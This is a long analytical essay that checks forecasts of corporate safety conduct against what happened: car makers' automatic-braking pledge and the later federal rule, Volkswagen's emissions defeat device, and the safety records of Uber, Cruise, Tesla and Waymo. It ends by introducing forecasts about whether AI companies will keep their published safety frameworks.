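An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect a vehicle ahead, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, negotiated the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. When IIHS (2016) announced the final version in March, twenty makers with more than 99 percent of the US market had joined. According to the NHTSA (2016) fact sheet, they would fit the system to virtually all vehicles (meaning 95 percent) weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) by September 2022, and to those weighing up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025.

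The makers helped draft these terms, which required only modest performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph would pass.

In January 2016, three consumer groups had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA; Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety; and Harvey Rosenfield of Consumer Watchdog led the campaign. According to NHTSA's reply in the Federal Register (2017), the groups argued that the technology was mature, and that a voluntary commitment could not replace a safety standard because nobody could enforce it. They also objected that the makers had set themselves easier tests than NHTSA's own.

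Ditlow called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" the day it was announced, in the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal a Safety Sellout* (2016). He expected makers to sell the brakes in option packages until 2022, at whatever price they could get. The advocates later sued NHTSA for ignoring the petition, and Claybrook said "Voluntary standards don't work" in Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*.

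Together, these statements are a forecast with a date, though a loose one. It can be scored if read as a prediction that many car makers would miss the deadline or fit brakes much weaker than a rule would have required.

NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017 and made the opposite forecast. It expected the promise, along with car ratings from the government, IIHS and Consumer Reports, to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and up to three years sooner. This was a broad forecast, because it relied on makers caring how they ranked. NHTSA also said it would watch their progress and could still write a rule later.

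### Who fitted the brakes, and when

Each maker publicly reported its numbers once a year. The table shows the percentage of vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds that had qualifying brakes in each year ending 31 August. It combines the figures that NHTSA published for 2017 to 2019 with those in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Makers could stop reporting once they reached 95 percent, so a few of the later figures repeat earlier ones.

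| Maker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 28 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
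| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
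| Kia | 11 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |

All twenty makers met the target. Ten had done so by 2020, while General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche met it only in the final year. General Motors went from 73 to 98 percent that year, as one would expect of a company that intends to keep its promise but sees no reason to pay for it early. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros may be partly due to incomplete reporting. Consumer Reports found that the brakes were standard on all of its 2021 models, but the company had not yet reported that they met the agreed performance.

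The makers also knew that others would publish their rankings. In IIHS's 2020 report, a Consumer Reports official demanded that the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", explain how they would catch up. Fiat Chrysler's rate rose from 14 percent that year to 96 percent two years later. The approaching deadline might have produced the same increase without any criticism.

Car makers were slower to add automatic braking where the promise let them delay. It set no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a maker could leave most of its large pickups and vans without the feature as long as its overall share stayed above 95 percent. In 2023 General Motors had fitted it to 98 percent of its lighter vehicles but only 6 percent of the heavier ones. Stellantis was the last company to reach the final milestone, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026),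 and did so by fitting the feature to every heavier vehicle it built in the year to August 2026.

Automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 49 percent in a study of cars built between 2015 and 2023, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. The study linked makers' data on 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. The reduction grew from 46 percent for the oldest models to 52 percent for the newest (MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*). Systems designed to detect pedestrians as well cut crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by only 9 percent.

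It is harder to say how many of those crashes the promise itself prevented. Tesla and Mercedes already fitted automatic braking to more than 95 percent of their vehicles in 2017, so the promise required almost nothing more of them, and good ratings gave the other makers a separate reason to fit it. Still, NHTSA's forecast about timing looks sound. It said that rules of this kind often took six to ten years to reach all new vehicles, so a rule begun in 2016 would have reached them all between 2022 and 2026. The makers passed 95 percent in 2023. The systems were also better than the advocates feared. By 2022, most of the makers' standard systems earned the top grade in the IIHS test, well above the promised minimum.

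### The stricter rule

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding standard after all, and the agency issued it in spring 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), by September 2029 cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The rule is far harder to satisfy than the promise was, since slowing a car from 25 to 15 mph removes only about a tenth as much energy as stopping it from 62 mph.

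The industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency refused most of the requests in November 2024, and the group sued on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The group represents every major car maker in the US except Tesla, according to Noble's *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*.

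The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says it supports automatic emergency braking and objects only to a standard that car makers cannot meet (*Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, 2025). It points out that only one vehicle met the stopping requirements in NHTSA's own tests. It also cites its members' 2016 promise, which they kept, as evidence of good faith. Consumer Reports, which helped monitor that promise, called the group's lawsuit against the rule "profoundly disappointing" (*Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*).

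The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalizes the change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. But the makers' objection is about how well the brakes perform, which that figure doesn't measure.

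The lawsuit is what one would expect from the makers' incentives, and it does not prove bad faith. The rule covers every new car and can lead to a recall if a model fails, whereas under the promise one vehicle in twenty could lack the brakes and no one could fine the maker. The promise also helped the makers because NHTSA cited it in 2017 as a reason not to regulate them. It is in a company's interest to keep a promise that holds off a stricter law, and a forecaster should expect the same company to resist the law when it comes.

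### Volkswagen's defeat device

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Depending on the design, the equipment that removes these gases burns extra fuel, wears out the soot filter, or uses up a fluid that the owner has to refill. US limits on nitrogen oxides became much stricter in the mid-2000s, just as Volkswagen was planning to win American buyers with diesel cars.

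Regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Such a test is easy to recognise because the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's engine software checked signals such as steering, speed and running time. It ran the emission controls fully when the signals matched a test and turned them down otherwise. Legally, such software is a defeat device. The EPA found that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road.

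Researchers exposed the cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europe that diesels could be clean, and assumed that cars sold under the strict American limits would prove this. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California in 2013. The BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit. The Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the state regulator's laboratory.

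The team published these results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it began recalling about 500,000 American cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars on the road in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted cheating on 3 September 2015, only after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, some 590,000 of them in the US.

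By 2020 Volkswagen put the total cost at €31.3 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, or about €2,800 for each affected car. But in the US, where it had sold only 5 percent of the affected cars, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $25 billion, or about $42,000 a car, more than the price of a new Jetta. Customers punished the company much less than US courts and regulators did. In 2016, the first full year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen overtook Toyota as the world's largest car maker.

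### Why the cheating was predictable

An outsider in 2006 had good reason to expect cheating. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled with the US government over software, installed in 1.3 million engines, that kept emissions low in the official test but let them rise in steady motorway driving, which saved fuel. The makers paid $83.4 million in fines, or $64 an engine. The whole settlement, including the development of cleaner engines, cost them about $1 billion, or $770 an engine. Volkswagen itself had paid $120,000 in 1974 over switches that shut off emission controls in some of its cars.

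Suppose cheating saved $300 a car. If getting caught costs $770 a car, as it did the truck-engine makers, cheating pays as long as the chance of detection is below 39 percent. The chance must have seemed much lower than that, since no one was measuring emissions on the road. If getting caught costs $42,000 a car, the chance has to be below 0.7 percent. Any plausible saving would lead to the same conclusion. Someone who used past settlements to estimate the penalty would have correctly predicted the cheating but underestimated its cost by a factor of more than fifty.

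Volkswagen's management says it made a similar mistake. When shareholders sued over its silence, the company argued that it had expected a fine like the $100 million that Hyundai and Kia paid in 2014 for overstating fuel economy, about $91 a car. Volkswagen had a legal interest in saying this, although the precedent it cited was real.

### The engineers' incentives and the company's

Precedents explain why the cheating might have looked worthwhile in 2006, but not why Volkswagen went on lying for 16 months after researchers had published measurements from its cars. Regulators were certain to keep asking, and each false answer added to the eventual penalty. Confessing in May 2014 would have been far cheaper for the company as a whole.

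Volkswagen described how the cheating began in a statement of facts that it accepted when it pleaded guilty in the US in 2017. In 2006, supervisors responsible for the engine realised that they could not meet the American limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they had software written to cheat the emissions test. Some employees objected, and a senior manager told them to continue and not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was damaging parts, so they made the software better at recognising a test.

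A manager in that position compares a certain loss now with an uncertain one later. For example, if admitting failure would cost the manager $200,000 in pay and promotion, while cheating carries a 5 percent chance of personal ruin valued at $2 million, the expected personal cost of cheating is $100,000, so the manager cheats. The billions the company could lose don't enter the calculation, because the manager won't pay them. Once the cheating has begun, confessing would bring on the personal ruin sooner, so the manager keeps quiet to at least postpone it. This reasoning is a reconstruction, but it fits both the 2006 decision and the 2014 silence, while the company's interest fits neither very well.

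Executives sometimes use the same point as an excuse. Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, told Congress in October 2015 that a couple of software engineers were to blame. The statement of facts describes a wider scheme led by supervisors. American courts later sent an engineer and a manager to prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more former employees. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, denies wrongdoing. He had set out to make Volkswagen the world's largest car maker by 2018. Such targets can make bad news unwelcome even if no one at the top orders a fraud.

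Treating a company as a single decision-maker therefore predicts poorly when the people who make a decision do not bear its main consequences. The game theorists in Kesten Green's study had a related problem with the steel company's board, whose choice depended on which managers prevailed. A forecaster should find out who decides, what their superiors judge them on, and whether they are likely to have left their jobs before anyone discovers the harm. Outsiders can rarely learn all of this, so any forecast about hidden conduct deserves less confidence.

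### What outsiders could measure

Some of the same companies were involved in both cases, so differences in corporate character can't explain why makers behaved so differently over brakes and emissions. US authorities also accused Fiat Chrysler and Daimler of hiding emissions software, and both paid large settlements. Daimler's Mercedes brand had been among the first to fit automatic brakes.

The difference lay largely in what other people could see. Anyone can check whether a car has automatic brakes, and IIHS and Consumer Reports ranked the makers every year. A good safety rating helps sell cars, so the sales department and the safety engineers probably wanted the same thing. But nobody routinely measured what a diesel emitted on the road. Owners could not notice the extra pollution, which mostly harmed other people, and their cars may even have performed better because of it. The threat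 of losing customers, on which the economists' models of reputation depend, was therefore very weak.

Measurement alone is not enough. Regulators did measure Volkswagen's emissions, but in a laboratory that the cars' software could recognise. Car makers engineer for the test, so the public benefits only if the test resembles real driving. Braking tests had some of the same problem. In 2022 IIHS reported that most pedestrian detection systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen, and it added a night test to the requirements for its awards. The European Union had made a similar correction in 2017, when it began requiring emissions tests on the road for new models. Brakes are unusually easy for outsiders to check. It is much harder to check driver-assistance systems, whose safety depends on how people use them, or AI companies' promises to test their models.

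### Verdicts

| Conduct | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting automatic brakes by the promised dates, 2016 to 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| The industry's fight against the 2024 rule | Hit | Hit |
| Makers' compliance with the 2024 rule | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Volkswagen's use of the defeat device, 2006 to 2014 | Hit | Hit |
| Volkswagen's concealment after the road tests, 2014 to 2015 | Hit | Miss |

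The verdicts on fitting the brakes rely on forecasts with known dates from the advocates and NHTSA, while the other verdicts rely on reconstructed forecasts. A narrow forecaster might have shared Ditlow's expectation that makers would sell the brakes to buyers willing to pay extra, but might not have expected makers to fit them to 95 percent of cars. Ditlow and the petitioners' criticism that the terms were weak was better supported, including by the example of General Motors' heavier vehicles.

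The broad forecast counts as correct on the defeat device only because it uses the penalties known in 2006, not what the device eventually cost Volkswagen. The rule that a company will do what it promised predicted the outcome for the brakes but failed for the diesels, which Volkswagen had certified as legal. The analysis of incentives therefore improved on that rule in the diesel case.

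## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo all set out to carry passengers in driverless cars under the same light federal rules. They treated safety differently, which incentives alone would not predict. Uber removed the second person from its test cars so that it could run more of them, while Google, where Waymo began, dropped a product because its testers trusted it too much.

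NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, had no performance standard for automated driving. Its 2017 guidance listed 12 safety topics and invited developers to report on them voluntarily, but the agency did not approve the reports it received. California required a permit for testing. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without the $150 permit that its competitors held. California cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, which required no permit or application.

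In March 2016, before the main events, Mary Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told a US Senate committee that companies were rushing out systems that were not ready and that someone would certainly die. Her forecast was about the whole industry, so it gives no reason to expect one company to behave differently from another.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator in the driver's seat had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the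 operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added that delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking.

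The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had designed its system to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had a technical reason for not running both systems, since their radars used the same frequencies. But Uber solved that problem within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have solved it before the crash.

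Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, and told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test cars. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, sent a warning to the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information, a technology news site. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes him as writing that "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He complained that senior managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks, and he recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 percent. Miller, who had previously worked on Google's cars, thought Waymo might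 have grounded its whole fleet over behaviour that Uber ignored, according to Gizmodo.

Miller was about to leave for a start-up run by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired, so he was not neutral. Uber's records also suggest a less serious problem than he described. They list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting scrapes that Uber did not list. Still, the NTSB confirmed his main complaint, that Uber supervised its operators poorly.

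The unit's leaders also had a reason to hurry that the rest of Uber did not share. Former staff said the leaders wanted to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride because they feared he would close the unit (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018)). Volkswagen's engineers had been in a similar position, because admitting failure threatened their own jobs before it threatened the company.

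Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it ran its cars on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It also set up a safety department independent of the developers. Investors valued Uber's self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019, but Uber transferred it to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

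### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise ended after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The car's software misclassified the event as a side collision, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her about 20 feet, and she survived with serious injuries.

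Cruise briefed officials the next day. It played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but in three meetings a poor internet connection kept officials from seeing that part, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the outside inquiry. Staff knew about the dragging but "remained silent", according to the inquiry report, quoted in OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it did not receive the full video until ten days later.

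Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, conducted the inquiry and found that Cruise had left out vital information but had not set out to deceive (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's leaders were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. The finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise later admitted, in a deal with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report.

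Cruise's fines were small, about $2.1 million in total: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to the Justice Department. The utilities regulator could have demanded $1.5 million, and Cruise at first offered $75,000, according to Fortune. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then halted its fleet nationwide. Nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff, according to CarScoops.

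In December 2024 General Motors (GM), which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them. GM cited the cost, the time still needed and the competition, so the collision was not the only cause. The DMV had also judged the cars unsafe, and Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had given a full account on 3 October. But Cruise could gain very little by staying silent, because regulators were bound to ask for the video.

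### Tesla and Autopilot

Tesla began with cars that people already owned, releasing Autopilot to them in October 2015. Autopilot steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. To check that drivers were paying attention, Tesla relied on a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that engineers had proposed tracking drivers' eyes and that executives had rejected the idea, partly because of its cost. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that eye tracking had been ineffective. GM, by contrast, launched a similar product in 2017 that used a camera to monitor the driver's face.

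After a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six car makers to monitor drivers better and to limit systems like Autopilot to suitable roads. By February 2020, all but Tesla had replied. In 2021, Tesla began using a cabin camera to check drivers' attention.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. The recall added stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its review in April 2024, having identified 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse played a part. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

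In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. That was a large award for one crash, but it equaled the revenue from about 30,000 sales of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance package, at the $8,000 it then charged.

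Tesla kept using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing until the state threatened its sales. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that the name misled buyers, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing there, and the DMV dropped the threat.

Tesla started its robotaxi service carefully, opening in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front of each (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Tesla had itself certified that the car met federal standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency was already investigating crashes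 in fog and glare, cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and Tesla's delays in reporting crashes (Condon, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*, 2026).

Outsiders struggle to judge this record because Tesla redacts much of what it files. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes with Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more cases. These counts don't show that the software caused the deaths. They also can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because millions of Teslas have the software and Waymo has a few thousand cars.

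### Waymo and the product Google dropped

Google had a product like Tesla's Autopilot about three years before Tesla sold it. In 2012 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. Google dropped the product and decided to build only cars that never need a human to take over. It described the test publicly in 2015, and John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave more details in 2017.

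A forecaster looking at near-term revenue would have expected Google to sell or license the system. Google didn't, but it gave up less than Tesla would have, because it made no cars and earned plenty from advertising. Google still moved quickly in some respects. In November 2017, weeks after Uber switched to single operators, Waymo was running cars in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat.

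Waymo has also published far more about its crashes. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. They excluded motorways and gave more weight to human crashes in the districts where Waymo drives most. They also assumed that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo's cars had 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

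The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but removing it only lowers the 79 percent figure to about 69 percent. The insurer Swiss Re, also working with Waymo, used liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Neither study covers enough miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. The American death rate is about 1.26 per 100 million miles driven, so even 56.7 million human-driven miles would be expected to produce fewer than one death.

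Waymo's good average safety record did not prevent its cars from repeating particular kinds of error. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus in Georgia while children were getting off (NHTSA). Waymo issued a recall in December but declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it believed it had already fixed the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The NTSB is investigating further incidents involving Austin school buses in January 2026. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026)).

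Also in January, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. Cruise had taken much longer to give regulators a full account.

Waymo had the most trouble on freeways. It opened them to passengers in November 2025, so the crash study does not cover them. In 2026 it recalled its robotaxis after several had driven past closure signs into construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem recurred, and on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, according to Paoletto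 (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every market, although the order banning it from freeways applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed lanes and once over police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

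### Why the four behaved differently

| Company | Owner's finances | Position at the time | Who takes the blame for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Lost about $4.5 billion in 2017 | Far behind | The company and its test operator |
| Cruise | Profitable car maker | Second to Waymo | The company |
| Tesla | Lost money every year until 2020 | Ahead in driver assistance, behind in driverless cars | Mainly the driver, except in robotaxis |
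| Waymo | Very large advertising profits | Ahead | The company |

Knowing who owns a driverless-car company is not enough to predict its safety conduct. A patient owner is the most obvious explanation for Waymo's caution, since Google's profits could support it for years without sales. But GM also funded Cruise for eight years, and Cruise was still careless about disclosure to regulators, even though GM was careful with its own driver-assistance product.

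A company that is behind has a reason to take risks. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, only weak teams take risks when each team knows only its own ability. Uber fits this prediction well. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles per operator intervention, while Waymo reported about 5,600, though the two companies probably counted interventions differently. Tesla does not fit, because it chose weak driver monitoring when it was ahead in driver assistance. The causation may also be reversed, since careful engineering may have put Waymo ahead.

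Engineering culture is harder to test. In January 2016 Levandowski, then at Google, urged co-founder Larry Page to put 1,000 cars on the road quickly and complained that part of the team was "afraid to ship", according to a Verge article by Sarah Jeong. Google did not follow the advice. Levandowski soon left, and Uber bought his new company and put him in charge of its self-driving work. Both companies evidently had impatient engineers, but they differed in whether managers listened to them. However, people usually judge a company's culture from the decisions it is supposed to explain. A forecaster needs a sign that is visible before those decisions, such as Uber's lack of a safety division.

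If fear of one fatal crash kept companies careful, all four should have been careful. But the consequences for a company depended very little on how severe the crash was. Uber's self-driving unit was still worth billions a year after a fatal crash, Cruise closed after a collision that killed nobody, and Tesla kept growing through many deaths. Tesla could blame drivers, who had agreed to supervise the car, whereas Waymo has no driver to blame, so the four companies did not face quite the same incentives. The difference was partly their own choice, because Google and Tesla could each have developed either a car that a driver supervises or one that needs no driver.

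Four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. Waymo alone had both a very rich owner and a clear lead, so its record fits both equally well. Tracking each company over time helps a little. After Tempe, Uber was still losing money and behind, yet it became far more cautious, so neither condition forces a company to take risks. Waymo kept its rich owner and its lead but had more trouble with regulators as it expanded. Its recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 eleven months later. More driving produces more incidents even if the cars are no worse, so this is only weak evidence that growth made Waymo less careful.

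### Verdicts

| Conduct | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Google's decision to drop driver assistance, about 2012 | Miss | Unscorable |
| Uber's single operators and disabled braking, 2017 to 2018 | Hit | Unscorable |
| Cruise's incomplete account to regulators, 2023 | Hit | Miss |
| Tesla's driver monitoring and use of the Autopilot name, 2015 to 2023 | Hit | Hit |
| Tesla's recall and change of marketing, 2023 to 2026 | Miss | Hit |
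| Waymo's response to the school-bus incidents, 2025 | Hit | Partly right |
| Waymo's halt on freeways outside California, 2026 | Miss | Hit |

These verdicts rest on forecasts reconstructed after the fact. The broad forecast can't be scored for Google or Uber because nobody could have estimated how much a death would hurt the company before one had happened. The forecast was wrong about Cruise, which risked its permits for almost no benefit. It was right about Tesla's early conduct because the expected penalty was low after NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without ordering a recall. In the school bus case, Waymo cooperated on the recall but not on suspending service.

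The companies' records would have been a better guide to their differences. By the end of 2016, Google had described the product it dropped, Uber had defied California over a $150 permit, and Tesla had kept selling Autopilot after a fatal crash. Someone who expected each company to continue as it had begun would have put Waymo and Uber at opposite ends of the range on safety, which a forecast based on their shared market could not do. Cruise had less of a record by then, so this method would have been little help in predicting its conduct.

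## AI companies' safety promises to governments and the public

Frontier AI companies have made many more written safety promises than the driverless-car companies did, and several people published forecasts of whether the AI companies would keep them. Most of the forecasts about drugs and driverless cars were reconstructed after the fact, so AI offers a better test of incentive-based arguments.

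### The forecasts

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that developers could predict that a larger model would be better overall, but not which particular abilities it would have. They warned that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy such models without understanding them. ChatGPT came out nine months later, and companies have since released much stronger models that nobody can fully explain. The forecast was right, but OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier model since 2020, so assuming that companies would carry on as before would have led to the same forecast.

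Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht were more specific in July 2024. They wrote partly about frontier safety frameworks, in which a company publishes rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Their argument contains four separate claims:

- Frontier companies will have to maximise profit, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training will not fund anything else.
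- Executives and investors will evade or abandon corporate structures meant to protect safety.
- Companies will discard their safety frameworks once these become inconvenient, and public pressure will not stop them.
- Companies will resist outside constraints, or shape them to suit themselves.

The claim about profit is too vague to test. Hermle and Leicht accept that a safe product is often the best one to sell, so a careful company and a careless one could both be maximising profit. The claim about corporate structures depends mostly on what happened to the nonprofit's control over OpenAI. The claims about frameworks and outside constraints apply to the whole industry, and there is now more than two years of evidence on both.

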